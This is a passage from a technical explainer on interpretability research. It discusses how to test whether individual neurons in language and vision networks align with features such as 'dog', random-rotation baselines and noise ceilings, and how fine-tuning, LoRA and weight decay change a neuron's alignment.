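The remedy is to choose the neuron on one set of texts and score it on another, called held-out data. de Varda and colleagues use 60 percent of their stimuli to choose the best axis and the sign of its correlation, 20 percent to tune the optimal rotation, and 20 percent for the final score. They keep paired well-formed and ill-formed sentences in the same part, because otherwise an axis could do well on the final test by responding to words the pair shares.

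Held-out data do not remove every effect of picking the best of many neurons. If all 14,336 weight vectors in a layer were random, the best one would have a cosine of about 0.064 with the dog direction. It would keep that cosine on any new texts, because the match, though accidental, is a property of the weights. One still needs the baseline for the best of N neurons, or a random rotation, to rule out such accidents.

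Noise also limits how well two measurements can agree. Under the assumptions above, the correlation across neurons between two independent measurements of the same network is exactly R. In the example, scores from one network on two sets of texts would correlate at only 0.5, so one could expect a correlation of at most 0.5 between a network and its fine-tuned version, even if every neuron had stayed the same. Researchers estimate this upper limit, called the noise ceiling, by measuring the unchanged network twice on separate texts. Using more texts reduces s² and raises the ceiling.

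The weight cosine also has a noise ceiling, because researchers usually estimate the feature direction from a sample of texts. Suppose they take the difference of means between 100 dog texts and 100 other texts, and each of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1 within each group. The noise in the estimate then has an expected squared length of 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100), or about 82. If the true difference of means has a length of 9, its squared length is 81, so noise makes up about half of the estimate's expected squared length. Two such estimates from separate texts would have a cosine of only about 0.5, and a neuron whose weights pointed exactly along the true direction would have a cosine of about 0.7 with either one. In general, if two independent estimates have a cosine of c, a perfectly aligned neuron would have a cosine of about √c with either one.

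To interpret the overlap between two sets of neurons, we need to know the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated measurements of the same feature. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, two random sets that each contain 5 percent of all neurons overlap by 5 percent. For a given piece of grammar in the trained model, two independently drawn sets of prompts select neurons that overlap by about 84 percent. *Representational drift in a code model* subtracts this 16 percent difference between prompt sets before counting any neurons as changed. The neurons selected for the keyword "for" in loops and in list comprehensions overlap by about 26 percent, which is five times the chance level but less than a third of the 87 percent that two measurements of the loop alone would reach.

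A noise ceiling depends on what differs between the two measurements. The two sets of Python prompts used the same eight code patterns for each piece of grammar and varied only the surroundings, such as variable names and nearby statements, so they agreed more than two sets with different patterns would have. When the study also resampled the patterns for the first saved version of the trained model, the average ceiling fell from 84 to 74 percent.

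## Whether neurons beat random directions in a trained network

Fine-tuning can break the match between a neuron and a feature only if the trained network has such a match. Researchers have tested for these matches in networks measured at a single point in training. In image classifiers, single units match recognisable concepts more often than random directions do. In language models, residual coordinates also beat random directions, but only by a small margin. MLP neurons look more promising, though the best evidence for them compares them with SAE features rather than random directions.

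### Two early tests that disagreed

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that the images that most strongly activated a single unit of an image classifier usually had something visible in common. The images whose activation vectors reached furthest along random directions in the same layer also had something in common, so they concluded that single units were no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

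Bau and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each object, part, material or colour. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions marked for that concept. As they gradually rotated all the axes of a layer, the number of concepts with a detector fell. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it.

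Both results can be correct, because the images that score highest along a direction are weak evidence of how closely it follows a concept overall. Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates and the images come from 100 equally common categories. Each category raises its own coordinate by 10, and every coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Along a random direction, the categories' average scores have a standard deviation of about 1, and the highest of the 100 is about 2.5. Because the noise is small, most of the top ten images out of 50,000 typically come from the category with the highest average. A person who saw only those ten images would find the random direction about as easy to name as a coordinate. But over all images, the random direction has a correlation of only 0.22 with that category, compared with 0.89 for the category's own coordinate.

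Counting detectors has the opposite weakness: it can make a small difference look large. If the units' overlap scores follow a normal distribution and a unit counts as a detector when it scores at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, raising every score by half a standard deviation would let 4.6 times as many units pass the same threshold. A steep fall in the number of detectors therefore shows that the axes matter, but not how much worse the typical unit's match became.

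Later studies have not fully settled the question. Bird describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to represent concepts on single neurons, but also lists studies that found no alignment or mixed arrangements.

### Shared axes in vision networks and brains

Researchers can also test whether axes are special without labelling concepts, by checking whether separately trained networks have similar axes. If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect them to be similar. Many standard measures can't detect this similarity because they compare distances between inputs, which stay the same under any rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) proposes an alternative that compares networks unit by unit.

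In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied tests of this kind to brain recordings and image networks. They found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The networks were given no information about which categories matter to humans, so the biological importance of things like faces and food cannot be the only cause of the shared axes.

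Two networks can share an axis that isn't interpretable. For example, both could have a unit that responds to the same mixture of fur, stripes and shadows, which no human label would fit. A network could also have an interpretable neuron, such as one that responds only to dogs, that no other network has. De Varda and colleagues therefore treat agreement between networks and agreement with features as separate questions, and test both in language models.

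### Residual coordinates in twelve language models

The study by de Varda and colleagues covers 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They include several sizes of GPT-2, two Llama models and three Mamba models, which do not use attention. All the units are coordinates of the residual stream, read after each block, so the results don't directly apply to a neuron like number 1,442 in layer 26 of Llama.

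Their random-rotation test, described above, compares a source model with a target, which can be another model, a brain recording or a set of feature labels. It pairs each target unit Yⱼ with its best-correlated source coordinate:

i(j) = argmaxᵢ |ρ_train(Xᵢ, Yⱼ)|

The score is the average held-out correlation over all d_Y target units:

score = (1/d_Y) Σⱼ sⱼ · ρ_test(X_i(j), Yⱼ)

where sⱼ is the sign of the correlation on the training texts. Several target units may share a source coordinate, so the two models can have different widths.

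De Varda and colleagues then repeat this with the source model's axes rotated by different amounts. Any rotation in many dimensions consists of rotations within separate planes, each by its own angle. To rotate the axes partway, they multiply all these angles by a fraction α. Setting α = 0 leaves the network's own axes unchanged, and α = 1 applies the full random rotation. If the network's own axes were arbitrary, the score would be the same at every α. They use ten random rotations and measure the score at 11 values of α.

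In a comparison between models, Pythia-160M was matched with each of the others on 627 sentences. The average score was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 for the fully rotated ones, a mean difference of 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). In all 12 pairs, the original axes did better and the score declined with α. This is strong evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary, but the effect is small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 percent of a target unit's variance, and one of 0.25 for about 6 percent, so most of the agreement between coordinates would exist for any choice of axes.

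One pair was two versions of Pythia-160M trained from different random starts. Their original axes matched better than any other pair's, with a score of 0.30, but rotation reduced the score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more similar overall but did not much increase the advantage of their original axes over rotated ones.

The same pattern appeared in brain scans of people reading the sentences. The best coordinate for each small region of the language areas had an average correlation of 0.065 in one experiment and 0.071 in the other. After a random rotation, the averages fell to 0.054 and 0.052.

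The tests closest to our question used linguistic features. The score is the label correlation from the first section for grammatical labels, and the ordinary correlation with the rating for word ratings, such as how pleasant people find a word.

| Feature | Advantage of the original axes over random ones | Models with an advantage | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ending on an invented word | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
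| Grammatical sentence (12 kinds of contrast) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of sight, hearing, touch and other senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings of emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The average advantage of neurons over random directions was positive for every feature at each of four depths in the network, although it was not statistically significant in 4 of these 20 combinations. It ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 across grammatical contrasts, and seemed larger for irregular word forms and agreement than for contrasts that depend only on sentence structure.

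For every target, the best rotation did better than the original axes in all 12 models, and by a wide margin for the linguistic features. For a single feature, finding the best rotation is much the same as training a linear probe, because one can rotate an axis to point in any direction. The gap therefore mostly shows that a probe combining many coordinates follows a feature much better than any one coordinate, as expected if features are directions spread over many units.

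To check whether the gap arises only because each feature gets its own rotation, De Varda and colleagues fitted one rotation to all the linguistic features together. The scores hardly changed. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because these features have only 23 targets in total and each model has hundreds or thousands of axes to assign to them. A language model also has to represent a huge number of other properties, so the experiment does not show that some rotation would make most coordinates interpretable at once.

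To test how many coordinates are needed to predict a feature, De Varda and colleagues trained linear probes on standardised activations and measured whether a few weights were much larger than the rest. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated on a few coordinates with the original axes than with randomly rotated ones. A probe can therefore rely more heavily on a few original coordinates than on a few rotated ones, even when no single coordinate follows the feature closely.

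They call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the best possible. An average advantage of a few hundredths is weak support for a claim about one coordinate, because it could come from a small number of well-aligned coordinates or from a slight advantage across most of them. To call a particular coordinate a dog coordinate, a researcher would need to show that it scores far above the best rotated axis.

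The advantage seems to be larger in vision. Khosla and colleagues later found that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in image networks and in the sensory areas of the brain. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may force a network to reuse the same units for grammar, meaning and reasoning, which would favour mixed responses. But the difference may also arise because units in image networks typically have their own nonlinearity, while residual coordinates in language models do not. Testing the MLP neurons of the same language models with the same rotations would help to separate the two explanations.

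### Circuits of MLP neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many MLP neurons a behaviour depends on. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is". The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one.

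They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce the behaviour. To test a candidate circuit C, one sets all units outside it to their average activations and computes

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every candidate unit set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. One also does the reverse, replacing the circuit's own units with their averages. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the preference should then disappear.

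Arora and colleagues chose the units by scoring each one on how much its activation differed between the singular and plural sentences, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects m. They scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 others. With a common way of estimating the effect, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. A newer method, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when calculating the effects, removed this difference. About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results. The figure of 200 counts a neuron twice if the circuit uses it at two positions in a sentence.

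Where the activations are measured matters just as much. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs used the output of the MLP block, after its last weight matrix has turned the 14,336 neuron activations into 4,096 residual coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of the neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these output coordinates. Both describe the same block's computation, but the last weight matrix spreads each neuron's contribution across many output coordinates, so a study that finds no meaningful "neurons" in the output has not tested the MLP neurons.

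The neurons can also have recognisable roles. In the chat version of the same model, Arora and colleagues studied questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

This is good evidence that MLP neurons are useful units for describing what a model does, but only indirect evidence about whether they align with features. Arora and colleagues compared neurons mainly with SAE features and other parts of the network, whereas testing alignment requires a comparison with randomly rotated neurons. Their test also covers only four kinds of short sentence, so a neuron in the agreement circuit may respond to many things besides plural subjects. The claim that most neurons have one main meaning is separate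 and more ambitious.

### Why a nonlinearity makes the axes special

In a network without nonlinearities, the axes would be arbitrary. Suppose a block multiplies its input x by a matrix W_in and then by a matrix W_out. For any rotation Q,

W_out Qᵀ Q W_in x = W_out W_in x

because QᵀQ has no effect. One could therefore rotate the hidden units in any way and get the same network. An element-wise nonlinearity σ, which acts on each hidden unit separately, removes this freedom because in general

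σ(Qh) ≠ Q σ(h).

A nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero turns two hidden units with values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1), so the negative value is still there. The network can switch off an unwanted signal along a neuron's own axis but not along an arbitrary direction, and training can make use of this.

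By this argument, the neuron axes differ from other directions, but it doesn't follow that training will place human concepts on them. Bird changed which axes are special to test whether activations move to them. In the small image networks described earlier, the nonlinearity acted along chosen directions, most of which did not coincide with the neuron axes. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions and showed no preference for the neuron axes.

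The layer Bird measured had no nonlinearity immediately before it, so the clusters had to come from what the earlier weights had learned. This is direct evidence that the nonlinearity causes the alignment, at least in small networks where Bird had removed other likely causes, such as normalisation. Activations clustered strongly around some of the special directions and hardly at all around others, so even in these networks a special direction does not necessarily represent something.

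Some evidence also suggests that good axes help a network perform its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image classifiers. They rewarded some for matching the axes of a reference network at one layer and others for differing from them. At every layer they tested, the networks trained to match were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. However, the similarity measure also depends on the overall arrangement of the data, so training a network to differ from the reference may have damaged more than its axes. The experiment would be easier to interpret if the second group had kept the reference network's distances between images and changed only the rotation.

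The architecture is probably not the whole explanation, since Robinson (2025) found that whether networks develop specialised, brain-like neurons also depends on how they are trained.

### Why residual coordinates might be special too

De Varda and colleagues also found a preference for one set of axes over others in the residual stream. The explanation above does not cover this case, because residual coordinates have no nonlinearity. One could rotate the whole residual stream by Q without changing the function the network computes, if every block that writes to it rotated its output by Q and every block that reads from it applied Qᵀ first. The normalisation step in Llama does not prevent this, because it divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and one can move the separate scaling of each coordinate into the next weight matrix. The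 function the network computes therefore does not explain this preference.

They suggest that it could come from Adam, the optimisation method that developers commonly use to train language models. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient g, so if one rotates the coordinate system, the updates rotate with it. Adam instead adjusts the size of each weight's update separately:

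Δw = −η m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's gradient and v is a running average of its square. On the first step, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount.

If two weights have the gradient (1, 0.01), gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam's first step moves equally along both, at 45 degrees to the first axis. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.70, 0.71), and Adam again moves equally along both axes. In the original coordinates, however, this new step lies along the first axis. Adam's update therefore depends on the choice of axes, so Adam can favour some axes even when the network's function does not depend on that choice.

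This explains how the residual axes could become special, but not why they would match linguistic features. De Varda and colleagues propose that the MLP neurons provide the connection. Adam also scales the update to each of a neuron's outgoing weights separately. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same things they do. Neurons in separately trained models can resemble each other, so in that case the coordinates would too. De Varda and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could check it by measuring whether the best-aligned coordinates receive their input from unusually few neurons.

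### The advantage grows during training

If training produces the special axes, a network's advantage over random rotations should grow during training. De Varda and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they compared two models with different random starts at 29 points in training.

The average advantage rose from a statistically insignificant 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. It rose at every model size, reaching between 0.009 and 0.017. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint, so the residual axes had not settled.

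In all but the smallest model size, scores for the original, rotated and best possible axes peaked between about 500 and 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The rotated axes lost more than the original axes, so the coordinates' advantage over random directions grew throughout. A researcher who tracked only the original axes would have missed this growth and concluded that the models' coordinates were becoming less alike after the early peak. Anyone following alignment through further training therefore has to measure the random baseline again at every checkpoint.

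## How fine-tuning preserves or changes a neuron's alignment

Standard fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on new texts, so any change in a neuron's alignment with the dog direction is a side effect. To judge whether fine-tuning preserved the alignment, we need to know how these adjustments change a neuron and how much alignment would remain after a change unrelated to dogs.

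### One gradient step

Take an MLP neuron with activation a = σ(w · x + b). Let δₖ be the downstream error on token k, meaning the rate at which the model's loss would rise if the neuron's activation on that token rose. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η, on a batch of n tokens, changes the incoming weights by

Δw = −(η/n) Σₖ δₖ σ′(w · xₖ + b) xₖ

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The update is a weighted sum of the neuron's own inputs. An input counts for a lot if the neuron's output matters to the loss on that token and the nonlinearity isn't flat there.

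A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so its slope is zero when the neuron is inactive. If a ReLU neuron stays inactive on all the fine-tuning data, its incoming weights get no gradient. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradient is proportional to the neuron's activation. If developers fine-tune a model on arithmetic and the neuron that detects dogs doesn't fire, its weights stay the same unless changes in earlier layers make it fire.

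Neurons in language models are rarely protected this completely. GPT-2's nonlinearity still has a slope of about −0.01 at an input of −3, so a nearly inactive neuron gets a small gradient. Because Adam scales each weight's update separately, a small but steady gradient can move a weight as far as a large one. A polysemantic dog neuron may also fire on many texts without dogs, so fine-tuning on those texts can change it. In Llama's gated neurons, the gradient for w_in is scaled by the gate's output, Swish(w_gate · x), instead of a slope, so plain gradient descent leaves w_in almost unchanged when the gate is closed.

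Only part of an update affects the alignment. For a small update and a feature direction d of length one, the cosine c changes by about

Δc ≈ Δw · (d − cŵ) / ‖w‖

where ŵ = w/‖w‖ is the neuron's own direction. The part of Δw that lies along w makes the weights longer or shorter without turning them.

For example, take a ReLU neuron with weights (3, 4) and no constant term. Its cosine with the dog direction (1, 0) is 0.6. The batch has two tokens. The first has input (2, 1) and a downstream error of −0.5. The second has input (−4, 1), for which the neuron outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the update. With a learning rate of 0.2 and the gradient averaged over both tokens, the update is (0.1, 0.05), which raises the cosine to 0.608. If the weights had been ten times as large, the same update would have raised it to only 0.6008.

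The length of a neuron's weight vector helps explain why training from scratch changes neurons much faster than fine-tuning usually does. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Random Feature Amplification*, analysed ReLU networks that learn to classify points from four clusters. Before training, a typical neuron's cosine with a cluster centre is of order 1/√D in D dimensions, as for any random direction. The starting weight vector is so short that a single large training step can be longer than it, and the cosine then rises to a level that doesn't shrink as D grows. A fine-tuned neuron starts with a much longer weight vector, and developers typically use small learning rates, so one step barely changes its direction.

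Training can change a neuron's alignment with a feature even when that feature is irrelevant to the new task. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the weight vector that controls a gate in a simplified language model block trained from scratch. When the majority of informative tokens determined the label, gradients grew along relevant directions and stayed negligible along irrelevant ones. When the label depended on how close together the informative tokens were, the vector's components along relevant directions hardly changed, while training reduced those along irrelevant directions.

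### What each score can detect

Fine-tuning can change how well a neuron matches a feature, or how the neuron affects the model, in four ways. These changes often occur together, but each alignment score detects only some of them.

| Change | Weight cosine, fixed target | Weight cosine, re-estimated target | Label correlation | Coordinate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's incoming weights turn | Usually changes | Usually changes | Usually changes | Usually changes |
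| Earlier layers alter the inputs but not the feature direction | No change | No change | Can change | Can change |
| The feature direction moves | No change | Usually changes | Can change | Can change |
| The neuron's outgoing weights change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The coordinate share here is the neuron's share of the dog direction among the MLP neurons in its layer, measured again after fine-tuning. This share can change even if the neuron doesn't, because it falls when other neurons respond more strongly to dogs.

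Changes in earlier layers are easy to miss because they can alter a neuron's responses without changing its weights. Neuron A in the toy network above had incoming weights (4, 3, 0), a cosine of 0.80 with the dog direction and a correlation of 0.32 with the label "dog". Suppose fine-tuning doubles the strength with which earlier layers represent questions, from 4 to 8. The neuron's weights and the dog direction stay the same, so the cosine is still 0.80. But the neuron now responds twice as strongly to questions, and its correlation with "dog" falls to 0.16.

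The scores all measure what activates the neuron, so none of them detects a change in its outgoing weights. Davies made the model answer "dog" by raising the output of neuron 1,442, which works only if the outgoing weights push the model towards that word. If fine-tuning changed those weights, the neuron could still detect dogs perfectly but no longer have this effect. Detecting such a change requires comparing the outgoing weights before and after fine-tuning or repeating the intervention on the fine-tuned model.

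How much fine-tuning appears to change a network can depend on the measure used. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.96 between activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, but as low as 0.557 between the SAE feature activations computed from them.

### What a random change would do

Suppose fine-tuning adds a random vector to the neuron's weights, with a length of ε times the length of w. In a space with many dimensions, this vector is nearly perpendicular to both w and the dog direction. The dot product of the weights with the dog direction therefore hardly changes, while the weights grow longer by a factor of about √(1 + ε²). A cosine of c becomes about

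c / √(1 + ε²), with noise of about ε / √(D(1 + ε²)).

The noise term is the standard deviation over random changes, and it is slightly smaller when c is large. For a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, with D = 4,096 and a starting cosine of 0.30, the formula gives:

| Relative size of change, ε | Angle by which the neuron turns | Expected cosine with the dog direction | Noise | Standard deviations above the random-direction baseline |
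|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.2985 | 0.0016 | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.268 | 0.007 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.212 | 0.011 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.095 | 0.015 | 6.1 |

A random change with the same norm as the original weights still leaves a cosine of about 0.21. The change would need about four times that norm to reduce the cosine to 0.073, the 5 percent threshold for a search through one layer. A neuron can therefore stay far above the random-direction baseline even if nothing preserved its match with dogs. A high score after fine-tuning means that some of the old match remains, but we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning preserved the feature better than other directions.

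Real updates are more likely to point in some directions than others because they are built from the neuron's inputs, which vary much more along some directions. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) compared the noise that comes from the choice of training examples with random noise added directly to the weights of small networks. The added noise moved the representations equally in all directions, while the noise from the choice of examples generally moved them more in some directions than others. The formula above is therefore a useful first estimate, but it can understate the change along directions in which the inputs vary strongly.

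### Low-rank adapters and weight decay

Many developers fine-tune models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which makes the changes even less random. Instead of changing a weight matrix W freely, they learn two thin matrices B and A and use W + BA. If A has r rows, the change in every neuron's incoming weights is a combination of those r rows:

Δwᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Aⱼ, with j from 1 to r.

With r = 16, fine-tuning changes the weights of all 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer within the same 16 of 4,096 dimensions. A dog direction perpendicular to all 16 keeps the same dot product with every neuron's weights, so its cosines change only if the lengths of the weight vectors do. If the dog direction lies entirely within those 16 dimensions, random changes of relative size ε shift the cosines by about ε/4, compared with ε/64 for unrestricted changes. One adapter could disturb many dog neurons at once, so we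 can't count them as independent cases.

The adapter's directions need not resemble the model's existing features. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) examined adapters with ranks from 4 to 32 and found that only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the features in the adapters' changes closely matched the original model's SAE features. If developers add adapters only to the attention blocks, the MLP neurons' own weights do not change. A neuron's weight cosine with a fixed target therefore stays the same, even if the neuron's inputs have changed considerably.

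Weight decay has a weaker direct effect. In its common form, it multiplies all weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. This shortens the neuron's weight vector without changing its direction. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay shortens the vector by only 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Over long training runs, weight decay matters more, because shorter weights turn more easily. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) analyses the state in which gradient updates lengthen a weight vector as fast as weight decay shortens it. We can estimate how fast the vector then turns. If each update has length u and is on average perpendicular to w, it adds u² to the squared length, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². These balance when

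u / ‖w‖ = √(2ηλ),

which is the angle, in radians, by which the neuron turns per step. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.4 degrees. Successive turns partly cancel if their directions vary at random, so 1,000 such steps would not turn the neuron by 400 degrees.

### Control directions at the same starting angle

A fairer comparison for the dog direction is a direction that started with the same cosine but has no known connection to dogs. No published study appears to use such controls to follow a neuron through fine-tuning, so the procedure here is a proposal. It is easy to construct the directions:

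v′ = cŵ + √(1 − c²) u

Here c is the neuron's starting cosine with the dog direction, and u is a random unit vector perpendicular to the original weights. Subtracting a random vector's component along ŵ and rescaling the rest gives u. Each v′ then has a cosine of exactly c with the original weights.

One draws perhaps 1,000 of these directions and computes their cosines with the fine-tuned weights w₁. An exact formula shows what the comparison measures. Let s be the cosine between the neuron's old and new weights, and let q be the direction of the part of w₁ that is perpendicular to the old weights. Write u_dog for the direction of the part of the dog direction that is perpendicular to them. Then

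cos(w₁, dog) = s·c + √(1 − s²) · √(1 − c²) · (q · u_dog).

The first term is what remains of the old match after the neuron turns by a given angle. It is the same for the dog direction and all its controls. The second term depends on whether the neuron turned towards the dog direction or away from it. For the controls, this term averages to zero.

Suppose a neuron with a starting cosine of 0.30 has turned by 45 degrees. The controls now have a mean cosine of 0.212 and a standard deviation of 0.0105. Three possible results for the dog direction illustrate the difference:

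| Final cosine with the dog direction | Standard deviations from the controls' mean | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | +6.4 | Fine-tuning preserved the match better than an arbitrary one |
| 0.21 | −0.2 | The match declined as much as an arbitrary one would |
| 0.15 | −5.9 | Fine-tuning specifically reduced the match |

All three values are at least 9 standard deviations above the random-direction baseline, so a researcher who used only that baseline would conclude that the neuron was still aligned each time. Comparison with the controls can also make a trivial change statistically clear. If the neuron has turned by only 6 degrees, the controls' standard deviation is about 0.0015, which is small enough to make a fall from 0.30 to 0.29 stand out. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference as well as its rank among the controls.

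The direction u should be chosen as carefully as random directions in a single network. An isotropic u lies mostly along directions in which the inputs barely vary, and gradient updates will hardly change the neuron's weights along those directions. The change along the dog direction, which comes from real activations, could then seem unusually large only because most updates occur in directions like it. Drawing u from a distribution with the same covariance as the neuron's inputs would reduce this problem. If the change along the dog direction is unusually large compared with isotropic controls but not with covariance-matched ones, the effect probably isn't specific to dogs.

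Random directions work as controls only when the target direction is fixed, because they have no meaning and so can't be re-estimated in the fine-tuned network. If the dog direction is re-estimated, the controls should be other real features with similar starting cosines, such as "car" or "winter", estimated from texts in both networks in the same way.

### Control neurons and repeated runs

The equal-angle directions show only whether one neuron kept its match with dogs better than its match with anything else. To tell whether the neuron was unusually stable, we need control neurons from the same layer with equal starting scores. The controls should also have weight vectors of similar length and fire about as often on the fine-tuning data, since both affect how far a neuron moves. If no other neuron in the layer matches dogs equally well, we can use neurons that match other features with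 the same score.

The starting scores must come from held-out texts that weren't used to select the neuron. Otherwise the dog neuron's score would drop more by chance than the scores of control neurons chosen less strictly, making the dog neuron look unstable.

A single fine-tuning run also can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the order in which the model happened to see it. Repeating the run with different random seeds, from the same starting weights, addresses this. Think of each neuron's change as a systematic part S, shared by all runs, plus noise N that differs between runs. If the noise in different runs is independent, the cosine between the changes in two runs is about

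‖S‖² / (‖S‖² + ‖N‖²).

A cosine of 0.8 would mean that about 80 percent of the squared change is systematic. Researchers can run far more repetitions with small networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) used over 10,000 copies of one trained network, each with a different random sequence of examples, to measure how fast its representations moved.

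Another useful check is to continue training on the original kind of data for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate. If the dog neuron changes as much in that run, further training alone could explain the change, without the new texts. This check is especially important for models that were still changing when pretraining stopped.

### When theory predicts preservation

Theorists disagree more about when fine-tuning damages old features than about whether it can. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) gave an early theoretical account of this damage. It uses the angles between whole subspaces of features. These angles stay the same if the units within a subspace rotate among themselves, so they can't show what happens to a particular neuron. More recent theories track individual neurons, but only in networks much simpler than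 a language model.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a network that already has one neuron for each of m features and must learn one more. Its spare neuron starts with very small weights in a random direction. The output weights adjust almost instantly, while the incoming weights change slowly. In this setting, the lengths of the incoming weights stay constant and their directions turn at a rate proportional to

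1 / ‖w‖².

One factor of 1/‖w‖ in the turning rate arises because a given update turns a longer vector less. The other arises because a neuron with longer incoming weights needs smaller output weights to produce the same result, which makes the gradient on its incoming weights smaller. If gradients are otherwise equal, a spare neuron with weights a hundredth as long as the others' turns 10,000 times as fast. As its starting length approaches zero, it learns the new feature before the old neurons move appreciably.

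This suggests that spare neurons could protect the dog neuron by learning what fine-tuning adds. But the proof assumes that the features are perpendicular to each other and that the old neurons start exactly aligned with their features. The fast adjustment of the output weights also matters, since Boursier and Flammarion note that training all layers at the same rate can substantially change the old features. We can't tell from the theory whether a large language model has suitable spare neurons.

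Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, get closer to the question of alignment scores. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns a task from the outputs of a weaker model that specialises in it. Each task has a feature direction θ, and the strong model starts with a separate group of neurons for each task. For every neuron that belongs to another task, they prove a lower bound of the form

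final cosine ≥ starting cosine − Õ(o² + e + χ/√s).

Here, s is the dimension of a subspace that contains the new task's feature, and o² is the share of the neuron's squared length that initially lies in that subspace. The error e is how far the new task's own neurons may remain from a perfect match. The factor χ is small if the old task has many neurons or has little weight in the overall reward. Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors, so the bound does not guarantee a specific cosine.

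Almost all training inputs lie in the new task's subspace. Weight updates are sums of inputs, so they mostly stay in that subspace too. A neuron with little of its weight there therefore gets little gradient, and little of its existing weight can be overwritten.

The bound depends on the strong assumptions that the inputs follow a normal distribution within the subspace, with few exceptions, and that the function linking the new feature to the reward is symmetric around zero. The proof covers only the incoming weights, so the network could still detect a feature but lose the ability to use it.

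In their second result, the model instead learns from correct labels on inputs spread equally over all directions, and many neurons for other tasks turn towards the new feature. This happens when their old feature is more similar to the new one than two random directions in the subspace would be. In the proof, the pull towards the new feature grows as a power of the neuron's existing match with it, the third power for the function in the simulation. The pull on a neuron that starts at 0.3 is then about 39 times the pull on one that starts at 0.088, ignoring the different sizes of the groups. An old neuron for a related feature can therefore reach the new feature before the neurons meant to learn it.

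Awano and Suzuki simulated weak-to-strong and standard training in 1,024 dimensions, with an old-task feature and a new-task feature whose cosine was 0.3. Under weak-to-strong training, the old task's neurons kept a cosine of about 1 with their feature. Under standard training, their cosine with the new feature rose to about 0.8. The published plot for this run does not include their cosine with the old feature, but it would still be about 0.81 if the neurons moved along the shortest path between the two features. The simulation therefore shows more clearly that old neurons align with the new feature than that they lose alignment with the old one.

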